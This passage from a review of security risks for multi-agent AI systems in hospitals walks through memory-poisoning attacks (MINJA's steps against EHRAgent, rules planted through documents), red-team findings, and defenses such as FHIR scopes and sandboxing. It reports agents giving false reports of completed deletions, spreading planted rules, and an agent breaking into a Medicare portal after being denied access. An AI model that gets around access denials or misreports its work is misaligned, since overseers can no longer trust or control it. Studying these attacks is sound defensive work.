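The most informative test removed the shared names and codes. In 207 cases, the service, place and date were all still visible afterwards, yet disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A filter that looks for sensitive words in each entry would miss the part of the risk that comes from links between entries. But a hospital can't just remove those links, because an agent has to know which drugs and results belong to the same patient.

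Filtering the answer had the best results in the table, but the filter received information about what each task permitted. A hospital would have to define this for its own tasks. Filtering raised completion mainly in tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details, with no similar gain in tasks judged on content. The agent was fairly weak, completing only about a fifth of the tasks even without a defense.

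MemJoin does not test agents in hospitals, and the kind of information hidden in its cases is often written plainly in a patient's chart. In a hospital, the risk would be greatest when an agent writes to someone who can't see the chart, such as the patient's employer or landlord.

### How remembered details draw out more

Memory also changes what people tell an agent. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied 300 simulated users, again outside a hospital setting, who each talked to a support agent in 80 sessions. Each user had 24 personal attributes taken from US Census survey records, including income, disability and health insurance. The agent saved a summary of every session but could read the summaries only in runs with memory. The researchers then asked a model to infer the user's attributes from all the saved summaries.

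By the later sessions, runs with memory revealed more about users than runs without it, for all four models tested. The difference arose after the agent had replied. Users revealed an attribute in about 21% of their opening messages with or without memory, but in 18.5% of their later messages with memory and 12.1% without it. More than a third of the agent's replies with memory mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session. A user might then confirm that detail and add another, which the agent saved.

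To test this explanation, the researchers edited the agent's replies for ten sessions, removing every mention of one randomly chosen group of attributes and leaving mentions of another group in place. A model newly inferred 58 of every 1,000 attributes in the first group, compared with 96 of every 1,000 in the second. The drop in first-time disclosures was about twice what the effect on the user's next message alone would predict, so one mention seems to lead to others.

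Refusing to answer didn't solve the problem for users. In runs where they avoided stating their attributes, refusing to discuss health insurance made the model more likely to guess "not covered" next. Its guesses became correct more often for uninsured users and less often for insured ones, and the two changes differed by 33 percentage points. Correcting a wrong guess would have revealed the true value. When users didn't correct a wrong guess, the agent sometimes saved it, despite instructions to record only what the user had said. Similarly, a hospital agent could assume that a patient has stopped taking apixaban and, if the patient doesn't object, present this in the next summary as the patient's own statement.

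The most effective defense was an instruction not to state, assume or ask about the attributes unless the user brought them up. In the two models tested, the summaries then revealed about as much as they did without memory, and the replies kept most of their improvement. Anonymizing the users' messages or the saved summaries lost much more of that improvement. A hospital would need to allow exceptions to the instruction, because an agent preparing a heparin order has to ask about other anticoagulants even if the patient doesn't mention them.

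The results depend mostly on how a language model behaves when it plays a user. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, and memory led to more newly inferred attributes for each. That supports the direction of the effect, but eight people are too few to estimate its size.

### Making EHRAgent answer about the wrong patient

Poisoning an agent's memory can cause more direct harm than disclosing its contents. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that made EHRAgent use one patient's data to answer questions about another. MINJA uses only questions that an ordinary user can ask, but it depends on a memory shared by all users.

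The attacker first asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that patient A's data is now stored under patient B's number. EHRAgent looks up patient B's data and saves the question with its own reasoning, which begins with that claim. The attacker then asks more questions about patient A, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves the earlier poisoned entries as examples and repeats their reasoning, even as the claim disappears from the questions. Eventually, the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about patient A with reasoning that leads to patient B's data. When a clinician asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve those entries and follow them.

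The researchers tested nine pairs of patients from MIMIC-III, with 15 attack questions and 30 later test questions per pair. EHRAgent, running on GPT-4, produced the false reasoning for 95.6% of the attack questions. It then switched to the wrong patient in 57.0% of the test questions. The paper's headline success rate of 76.8% averages this result with those from a test on swapping medicines, an online shopping agent and an agent that answered exam questions. EHRAgent's performance on questions about other patients hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

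In that test, EHRAgent's memory began with four legitimate entries, and the researchers mixed the attack with 50 harmless questions, none of them about the victim. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with smaller models in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They compared an empty memory with one that held six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim, and found that the correct entries about the victim made the attack much weaker.

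| Memory before or during the attack | Model | Injection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues: 4 entries, 50 harmless questions | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Dong and colleagues: 4 entries, 100 harmless questions | GPT-4 | 82.2% | 31.1% |
| Sunil and colleagues: empty | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 62% |
| Sunil and colleagues: 6 entries | GPT-4o-mini | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Sunil and colleagues: empty | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 52.94% |
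| Sunil and colleagues: 6 entries | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.95% | 0% |

The attack success rates in the two studies are roughly comparable, but the injection rates aren't. Dong and colleagues counted how often an attack question produced the false reasoning, while Sunil and colleagues seem to use the term partly for how often a poisoned entry reached the model's input during a later question. They attribute the lower rate with GPT-4o-mini to the search, which ranked the correct entries about the victim above the poisoned ones. Llama still accepted the poisoned entries but followed the correct examples.

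The attack also succeeded more often when the search returned more entries. With four attack questions and the same six legitimate entries, its success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 6% to 38% when the search returned ten entries instead of three. Against Llama, it rose from 0% to 27%. MEXTRA also extracted more when each search returned more entries, so a hospital has two security reasons to limit how many entries each search returns.

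The replication, however, used only one pair of patients and one question about the length of a stay in intensive care. The attacker asked at most four questions, compared with 15 in the original study. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the false explanation, but percentages such as 6.67% and 52.94% can't come from 50 runs, so it is unclear how many runs each figure represents.

Sunil and colleagues argue that the attack would rarely succeed in a real hospital system because the system would hold so many entries. That may be true for a patient with a long history in the agent's memory, but it is less reassuring for one who arrived an hour ago, because the memory may hold no correct entries about them. An attacker could deliberately choose such a patient.

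Separating the memory by user would stop MINJA, because the clinician's search could no longer reach the attacker's entries. Separating it by patient would not, since the poisoned entries concern patient A and would sit in patient A's memory. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone else's account, but that requires a stolen login, whereas the attack they tested works from the attacker's own account. The bigger drawback of separating memory by user is that clinicians could no longer benefit from questions their colleagues had already solved. Limiting the agent's permissions to patient A's chart would also help, since it could not fetch patient B's data even if a poisoned entry led it to try.

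### When a trust score accepts the attack

A hospital could also check entries before the agent saves them. In one test of this, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any question suggesting that one patient's data was stored under another's number. GPT-4o caught 131 of the 135 attack questions about patients in MIMIC-III but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. The study doesn't report how many harmless questions it flagged under the first instruction.

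Sunil and colleagues tried a broader method, in which software gives each possible entry a trust score from 0 to 1. A model checks whether the code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. The software also looks for typical redirection phrases. It saves only entries with high scores and lowers the scores of saved entries as they age.

The method failed in opposite ways with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the trust filter rejected all 23 possible entries, none of which scored above 0.4. This kept poisoned entries out but left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of them contained the attacker's false instructions.

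Adjusting the threshold more carefully, as the researchers recommend, would not have fixed the Gemini run. All the rejected entries scored 0.4 or less, so every threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have produced the same result. The accepted entries, both harmless and poisoned, had identical scores, so no threshold could separate them. In the GPT-4o-mini run, a lower threshold would have accepted some entries, but the paper doesn't show whether the harmless ones scored higher than the poisoned ones. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the score included a comparison with known correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for new questions.

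The same paper more promisingly suggests checking what an entry would do against a source the attacker can't change. For example, a model may accept a false claim that a patient's data has moved, because hospitals do sometimes merge duplicate records. Ordinary software could look up both patient numbers in the hospital's patient index and reject the entry if nobody had merged them. Sunil and colleagues have not tested this check, and it would work only for claims the hospital can verify in a database.

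Making entries expire doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The lower scores for older entries made no difference in the Gemini run, where the filter would still have let the agent retrieve all 82 accepted entries. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison the memory just before the victim uses it. Expiry is more useful against accidental carry-over. For example, the software could delete a heparin rate when the infusion ends.

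### Planted rules in newer agents

EHRAgent saves past questions as examples, but many newer agents also save preferences and standing rules. An outsider without an account can then poison the memory through a document. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 synthetic business cases. In one case, a note told the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense reports. The researchers removed the note, started a new session and asked for a routine report.

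Researchers tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59.38% to 76.39% of later tasks, depending on the combination of agent and model. On average, it made the attacker's choice in 55.71% of these tasks while completing the rest of the work with no visible sign of trouble, so a reviewer who checked only whether the report was complete would have missed the attacker's influence.

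These percentages leave out cases in which the agent never saved the rule. The set-up also favored the attacker, because the task included adopting a working convention, and the researchers asked a second time when the agent didn't save the rule at first. A smaller test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gives a better idea of how often the complete attack works. The agent read a web page containing a request to remember to rank one seller's product first. It saved the rule in 60% of cases and later chose that product in 42.5% of all cases, compared with 2.5% after a page without the request.

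The planted rules lost their effect only slowly. In another test, Claude Code worked through four unrelated sessions between reading a rule and getting the chance to apply it. When it had saved the rule at the start, the rate at which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. A hospital would therefore have to delete such rules instead of waiting for new work to displace them.

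Dash and colleagues measured both steps of the attack on OpenClaw and another agent, HERMES, using 3,240 test cases and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The false instruction got into memory in an average of 34.25% of cases with OpenClaw and 66.67% with HERMES, which the study counts as a successful attack even if the agent never acts on the instruction. Once saved, the instruction affected a related task in a later session in 17.40% of cases with OpenClaw and 64.70% with HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

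Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its whole memory into the model's input at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves entries only when it decides to search for them. The difference was greatest for false statements presented as ordinary facts, which entered HERMES's memory in 64.50% of cases and OpenClaw's in 8.33%. A false drug history in a referral letter is one such statement, so a hospital should define narrowly what its agents may save.

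Filters designed for prompt injection were less effective against such statements. PromptArmor, which missed every persuasive passage in two of Sakib and colleagues' tests, detected 84% of the memory attacks with obvious signs, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal information. Its overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62% after it was adapted to memory attacks.

Dash and colleagues propose adding a provenance label to each entry to show its source, but they did not test this. With these labels, the device agent could accept a heparin rate only if it came from a signed order, not a letter. Agents would have to keep the label whenever they summarize or copy an entry, or a claim from a letter could reappear as the intake agent's own knowledge. Labeling would also help staff find and remove everything that came from a document they later learn is false. The labels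 would be less useful against MINJA, whose entries come from a person with a valid account.

Requiring a person to approve new entries could stop both kinds of attack, but none of these studies tested that either. The reviewer would have to see the agent's reasoning as well as the question, because MINJA's final entries look harmless without the reasoning. Staff couldn't realistically approve everything that four agents save in a day, so a hospital could require approval only for entries that might affect treatment. It could also stop the agents from saving drug doses, since they can read the current dose in the signed order.

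## What live deployments, incidents and surveys show

Controlled experiments measure how often an attack succeeds, but the researchers decide beforehand what the agents can do and who can talk to them. Reports from live systems include problems that experiments tend to leave out, such as badly configured software, people who keep asking after a refusal, and warning emails that nobody reads. Because these reports describe single cases, they can prove that a failure is possible but can't show how common it is.

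### Six agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and persistent memory, and let them run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which Dash and colleagues also used in their memory tests. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents exchanged messages with people and one another on Discord, a chat service.

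Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, usually targeting ones they didn't own. No hospital took part, and the medical details in the test emails were fictitious.

One researcher accused an agent called Ash of violating his privacy, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day. Ash sent him 124 records, each with the sender's address, the subject and a message number. Most had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash also sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

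Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented owner. The researchers had planted an email containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it unredacted. A hospital agent could fail in the same way by refusing to state a patient's diagnosis and then forwarding the referral letter that contains it.

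To test impersonation, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave away administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded this way.

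Hospital staff sign in with accounts, so a changed display name would probably not fool a hospital's software. A false name could still work in messages between agents. If the pharmacy agent in the invented four-agent system recognized the ordering agent only by the name in a message, anyone who could message the pharmacy agent could pose as the ordering agent. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should check the sender's login in every session, because a model may forget or ignore an earlier warning.

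### How one agent passed on planted rules

In a live example from the same study, an agent passed an attacker's rules to another agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed the new rules when the researcher reminded it to check the document. It sent an email that tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down, and it removed people from the server whom the document listed as banned.

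Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the rules, although nobody had told it to share them. Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent, but they report no harmful action by Jarvis as a result. The case therefore shows that the rules reached Jarvis but not that they took control of it.

The attack also exposes a gap in reviewing memory entries as a defense against memory poisoning. A reviewer checking the entry when Ash saved it would have seen a link to a harmless document, because the researcher added the harmful rules later. A hospital could avoid this by storing a fixed copy of any document an agent relies on, or by forbidding memory entries that link to documents outside its control.

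False statements spread even more easily than rules. In a later test, a researcher again impersonated Ash's owner and claimed that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and laboratory members were asking about it within minutes.

### False reports and successful refusals

Some agents also reported work they hadn't done. Ash agreed to delete a confidential email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the provider's online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the email program. Ghafouri's judges sometimes accepted such false reports. A hospital agent could likewise accept another agent's false report that it had canceled an order, so it should check the order's status itself.

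The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused to broadcast a planted message to other agents, even when the researcher encoded the instructions or put them in an image. Jarvis, which had disclosed the medical details, refused to change a bank account number stored on the email server. That refusal is mildly encouraging for hospitals, where altering a record can be more dangerous than reading it.

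Communication between agents sometimes helped. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to explore their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests.

In another test, both agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they confirmed the owner's identity by asking the Discord account that the email said was compromised. Each then treated the other's agreement as support for its conclusion. Neither had an independent source, which is also the problem when several agents vote after reading the same medication list.

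These results can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues chose cases that illustrated different problems and did not record every unsuccessful attack. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the software for scheduled tasks often failed, so the study provides little evidence of what such agents would do if left alone for two weeks.

### Record access that left no trace

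In September 2026, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told a conference that the company had used an AI model to find security flaws in its own software (Hook, 2026, *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*). The model was Claude Mythos. Anthropic had limited its first release, in April, to a restricted group of organizations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

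The most serious reported flaw concerned the audit trail, the protected record of who accessed or changed data, when, and on whose authority. Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, told the New York Times that some configurations of the patient portal MyChart could let someone view patient records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* adds that Epic was testing how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records. The flaw was in MyChart, and no hospital's own agents had malfunctioned.

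Neither Faulkner nor Epic reported an attack or leak, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). This is less reassuring than it would be for most flaws, because hospitals normally look for signs of an intrusion in the audit trail. Network logs might still contain some evidence, but they would not necessarily show which charts an intruder had opened.

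The tests didn't show whether an intruder could also change records without leaving a trace. Christopher Rowland, the Times reporter who covered the story, told Wisconsin Public Radio that such an intruder might remove penicillin allergies from thousands of charts, and the hospital would not know which ones.

In the four-agent system, a deleted allergy would get past the pharmacy agent just as the missing apixaban did. Defenses against planted text would not help, because a deletion leaves no suspicious sentence to find. The hospital would need an independent copy of the allergy list, or staff would have to ask the patient.

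Accounts of Epic's response differ. Faulkner said the company had paused hundreds of projects and would spend about six more weeks on security work. A day later, a spokeswoman said the development schedule had not changed since Epic presented it to customers in August. Both statements could be true if Epic had already planned the pause by August.

Installing the fixes may also take time. Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire, told Hook that a hospital can't shut down its system for an hour to update it, as a bank can. He also sees a trade-off in so many hospitals using Epic's software. The company can afford the best models to look for flaws, but an attacker who finds a flaw first could use it against many hospitals.

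### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and there is no report that anyone told it to break in. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

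The portal denied the agent's request for information. The agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or login details. It also found no sign that the agent had deleted data or kept a way to get back in. The portal apparently held no patient data, which is the strongest reason to think that none leaked. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it contained aggregated medical statistics rather than individual records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

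The Australian government learned of the break-in almost three months later. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, but didn't notify Services Australia until September 10. The team sent the warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

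Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In this case, the agent had a harmless task, met a restriction and found a way around it, although nobody had planted an instruction or a false fact for it to follow. The experiments with planted text did not test this danger. A hospital agent that couldn't open a laboratory result might likewise look for another way to get it, especially if it could run code or use a web browser.

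Limiting an agent to a short list of FHIR tools would leave it fewer options, but the Medicare case shows a limit to that protection. The agent got in through a public page because the page's server accepted instructions it should have rejected. A hospital would have to test the servers behind its agents' tools as well as restrict the tools. The case is a poor guide to how often this would happen with the products hospitals buy, since those should have safeguards that this agent lacked.

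### What hospitals expect and how prepared they feel

Surveys can show how ready organizations feel for such incidents, but not how often they occur. The security company Semperis commissioned a survey of 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that 75% of the survey's health-care respondents expected AI-driven attacks on their identity infrastructure, the systems that control who can log in and what they can do. Only 27% were confident of a full recovery if an AI agent exposed administrator credentials.

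An attacker with administrator credentials is a more serious threat than one with a single agent's login, because they could change the permissions of every agent, including the restrictions that keep an intake agent from writing to other agents' memory. Recovery would involve finding and reversing those changes as well as replacing passwords.

TechTarget describes the 27% of respondents as "confident" in one place and "very confident" in another. If the second wording is right, some of the other 73% may have been fairly confident. The article doesn't say how many of the 1,100 respondents worked in health care. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction.

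Semperis also sells products that protect and restore identity systems, so it benefits if customers feel unprepared. This gave the company an interest in which questions the survey asked and which results it publicized, though it doesn't make the answers false. Respondents in banking, education and government gave similar answers, so the survey doesn't suggest that hospitals are unusually unprepared.

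The answers about current practice are more useful because they depend less on how people feel. About 66% of health-care respondents said their organizations registered, authenticated and authorized AI identities, and nearly half said they did this separately from human identities. An organization that doesn't register its agents may struggle to identify which accounts to shut down after an incident.

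About 29% said they already used AI agents for security-related help-desk tickets, and 60% planned to within a year. These tickets can include requests to reset a password or restore access, and an impostor would be likely to use such a request to try the trick that worked on Ash. A help-desk agent that accepted a false identity could give the attacker a valid staff account, and with it the access needed to plant text in a patient's record.

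### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

False entries may already have reached real patient records without AI agents. In January, Epic (2026) announced that it and several health-care providers were suing Health Gorilla, a health information network, and a group of other companies. The plaintiffs allege that the companies posed as care providers, improperly obtained nearly 300,000 patient records, and inserted junk data into charts to make it look as if they were treating the patients.

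These are allegations, but they describe a plausible way for planted text to reach an agent. Hospitals exchange records through such networks so that clinicians can see a patient's full history, and an agent reading the chart would receive the junk data too. Like the sender of a false referral letter, the companies would not have needed to break into a hospital's system.

None of the studies, news reports and company statements described here documents an incident in which clinical agents harmed a patient or exposed PHI by acting on one another's output. These sources are not a complete survey, so a public report of such an incident may exist elsewhere. The table shows what each live case involved.

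| Case | Hospital | Patient data | Several agents | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test of OpenClaw agents | No | Fictitious medical details | Yes | Researchers acting as attackers |
| MyChart flaw | Software that hospitals use | At risk, but no reported leak | No interacting clinical agents | None reported |
| Medicare portal | No | None, according to officials | One agent reported | No human attacker; the agent broke in |
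| Health Gorilla lawsuit | Yes | Nearly 300,000 records, according to the lawsuit | No AI agents | Companies accused of fraud |

Hospitals can take a long time to discover even large breaches. Michigan Medicine told its patients that the unauthorized access described in Epic's lawsuit lasted from October 2023 to November 2025. If such misuse can continue for two years, a lack of reports about recently connected agents is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

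An error passed between agents would also be hard to recognize. Suppose the intake agent wrongly removes apixaban from the medication list, and the patient bleeds after receiving heparin. Because a doctor signed the order and a pharmacist approved it, staff might record the bleeding as a side effect or an ordinary medication error. To find the real cause, they would have to trace the change in the list to the intake agent and then to the letter. If the false statement had passed through the agents' shared memory, the chart might contain no sign of it.

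Hospitals also have little experience with connected agents. Epic's Ergo Visit, in which one agent uses what a patient has told another, was still in limited use in August. If reviewers examined 1,000 such visits and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. In a health system with 100,000 such visits a year, that rate would mean 300 harmed patients.

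## Designs that limit permissions and isolate agents

A misled agent can do only what its login, tools and network connections allow. By restricting these, a hospital can limit the damage from a false letter or a planted instruction even if the agent acts on it. Standards for narrowing access to patient records are fairly mature, but designs that combine such limits for several agents are mostly prototypes, and their creators have tested only parts of them.

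### Narrowing access with FHIR scopes

Before requesting data from a FHIR server, a program obtains an access token, a temporary digital pass that it attaches to each request. The token carries scopes, short codes for what the program may do. HL7, the standards organization behind FHIR, defines how to write scopes in its *SMART App Launch* specification.

A scope combines a range of patients, a type of resource and a set of actions. The prefix "patient" covers one patient, "user" covers everything the logged-in person can access, and "system" covers whatever the hospital has granted a program that runs without a user. Single letters stand for creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching. The scope "patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs", for example, lets a program read and search one patient's allergies but not change them. The EHR supplies that patient's number along with the token, so the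 model does not select the patient.

A hospital can also add search terms to a scope, for instance to allow laboratory results but no other observations. A draft edition of HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, since superseded, required US servers to support both these narrower scopes and scopes for whole resource types.

A scope can still permit more than the task requires. HL7 gives the example of an app that needs to add blood pressure readings but receives permission to add any kind of observation. The problem would be more serious for an ordering agent, because permission to create a MedicationRequest normally covers active orders as well as drafts. It is safest if the ordering tool sets the status to "draft", whatever the model writes.

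Wildcard scopes are riskier still because they cover every type of data the server offers now or will offer later. An agent approved today could read genetic results as soon as the hospital adds them to the server.

Too little access can also be dangerous. A hospital's own rules may restrict an account further than its scopes do, and the server can then report a search as successful while leaving out some results. A pharmacy agent could receive a medication list without apixaban, with no sign that anything was missing. Before connecting the agent, staff should compare the list its account receives with the one a pharmacist sees.

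### Limits on time and task

Access tokens expire, but a program may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Some refresh tokens keep working after the user has gone offline. An agent that checks one order and stops does not need a refresh token.

*SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), a draft specification from the Argonaut Project, describes a way to set precise limits on a program's access to health records. A trusted organization signs a ticket that states whose data it covers, what the program may do and when the ticket expires. The hospital that holds the record verifies the signature and gives the program a local access token with the same limits or tighter ones. The issuer can tie the ticket to the program's cryptographic key, so that a thief couldn't use the ticket without the key. The issuer can also revoke a ticket before it expires, which is after one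 hour in the draft's main example.

Most of the draft concerns access between organizations, such as a patient's app collecting records from several hospitals or an insurer reviewing a claim. A hospital would have to adapt it for agents that work inside its own systems. The Argonaut Project also leaves each hospital or network to decide whether AI agents may use tickets.

Revoking a ticket doesn't automatically cancel a refresh token that a hospital has issued based on it. A proposal in *SMART Permission Tickets* would let the ticket's issuer set a limit on such derived credentials.

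Scopes also don't record what a request is for. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would tie each token to a specific task and a declared purpose, because agents act quickly, often without a person present, and pass work to other agents. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an internet standard. With such a token, a pharmacy agent could read laboratory results to check one heparin order but not to answer an unrelated question from another agent.

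### What the pharmacy agent would be allowed to do

Suppose a doctor signs a heparin order for patient 4417. Ordinary software then requests a token for the pharmacy agent. The token covers this patient and this order, and expires after ten minutes. The table shows permissions a cautious hospital might choose for the invented four-agent system.

| Action | Pharmacy agent's permission | Human approval |
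|---|---|---|
| Read this patient's signed orders, medication list, allergies and laboratory results | Allowed until the token expires | A nurse has already confirmed changes to the medication list |
| Record "no problem found", "possible problem" or "could not check" | Allowed for this order | The pharmacist reviews the result |
| Put the order in the verification queue | Allowed for this order | None needed |
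| Verify the order or release the drug | Blocked | The pharmacist verifies |
| Change the drug, dose or rate | Blocked | The doctor signs a new order |
| Change the medication list or write to the shared memory | Blocked | A nurse confirms changes to the list |
| Read another patient's chart or contact an outside pharmacy | Blocked | Staff use their own accounts |

If the agent tried to follow a planted instruction to open another patient's chart, the server would reject the request. The agent also couldn't pass the instruction on through the shared memory, and the fixed check results leave little room to pass it through the queue. Software could show the pharmacist the record entries behind a possible problem, so the agent would not have to explain the problem in its own words.

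An allowed action can still be clinically wrong. If the medication list omits apixaban, the agent can record "no problem found" without exceeding its permissions, so the hospital still needs the nurse to confirm the list and the pharmacist to do the final check.

### Checking each request before it runs

A hospital could instead tell the agent in its instructions which data to leave alone. *Accessed, never disclosed*, the study of agents that opened identifying details they didn't need, compared two written policies, one stricter than the other. Under the stricter policy, three of the five models still opened the details unnecessarily in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, mostly because the user had told them to ignore the policy or claimed to have approval. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so, and GPT-5.5 stopped once its instructions discouraged unnecessary access. But under the milder policy, Claude also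 skipped 15.4% of the look-ups that a task required.

The study then tested a gate, a separate check that allows or blocks each request before the tool runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro had made 1,356 unnecessary requests and 3,832 necessary ones under the strictest policy. When DeepSeek also served as the gate, it allowed 12 of the unnecessary requests and blocked 48 of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unnecessary requests and blocked 22 of the necessary ones.

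A simple rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but this was almost guaranteed because the rule used the same labels that defined which requests were necessary. The two models had received the same criterion in words. The test also didn't cover instructions planted in a record. Still, the result suggests that a hospital doesn't need a second model when it knows an agent's task in advance. For example, the pharmacy agent never needs a patient's phone number or address, so the hospital can leave out the tool that retrieves them.

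*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to actions. In its design, an agent can propose an action, such as sending a referral, but has no permission to carry it out. Rule-based software first checks the agent's permissions and the source of each claim. It then checks whether the required earlier steps are complete, whether the proposal is consistent, and who is responsible for it. The software can approve the proposal, return it for correction, or block it and alert a person. A connector, a small program with permission for only that kind of action, carries out approved actions. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

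To test the checks, Wu and colleagues inserted faults into proposals for moving patients to skilled nursing facilities. The faults included invented policy numbers, outdated patient information and unfinished steps reported as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals based on synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on de-identified records. The researchers derived the faults from the rules the software enforces, so it might catch fewer of the mistakes that agents make on their own.

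The test also does not show that the software would approve sound proposals. It approved none of the proposals, including those without an inserted fault, partly because the data lacked required admission forms and insurance records. The checks were fast, taking about a tenth of a second in a process that lasted around 25 seconds.

EHR vendors could also be an obstacle. Wu and colleagues point out that vendors generally let outside software read records through FHIR but restrict its ability to place orders or send referrals. A hospital might have to negotiate permission for those actions or use the vendor's own platform, which may not offer the same checks.

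### Maiti's four layers for nine agents

Narrow FHIR permissions give little protection if an agent can also run commands on a computer that stores other passwords. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an architecture meant to address this problem for nine agents at a health-care technology company. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software used in the *Agents of Chaos* laboratory test. They appear to have worked on software and operations rather than patient care, because they could contact services such as GitHub for program code and Slack for messages.

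The first layer is a sandbox. Each agent runs in a container that separates its files and programs from those of other agents. A program called gVisor intercepts the container's requests to the underlying operating system. If an attacker gets the agent to run a harmful command, the damage should stay inside the container.

The second layer keeps passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach. When the agent needs an outside service, it sends the request to a proxy in a separate container, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still send requests through the proxy.

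The third layer is a network allowlist, which blocks connections to any destination the company has not approved for that agent. Maiti's example lists would let software development agents reach GitHub but not Slack, and the reverse for operations agents. The company would have to keep the lists up to date, because internet services often change their network addresses.

The fourth layer is meant to help the model recognize untrustworthy text. Software attaches the sender's identity to each incoming message and labels forwarded messages, chat history and tool output as untrusted. Under standing rules, the agent must not treat quoted text as commands and must ask a person when in doubt. Maiti considers this the weakest layer because it works only if the model follows the rules, whereas the other three don't depend on the model.

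The paper's abstract describes all four layers as implemented, but a later section calls the full architecture the "current migration target". The table shows how much of it was in place in March 2026.

| Layer | In place by March 2026 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
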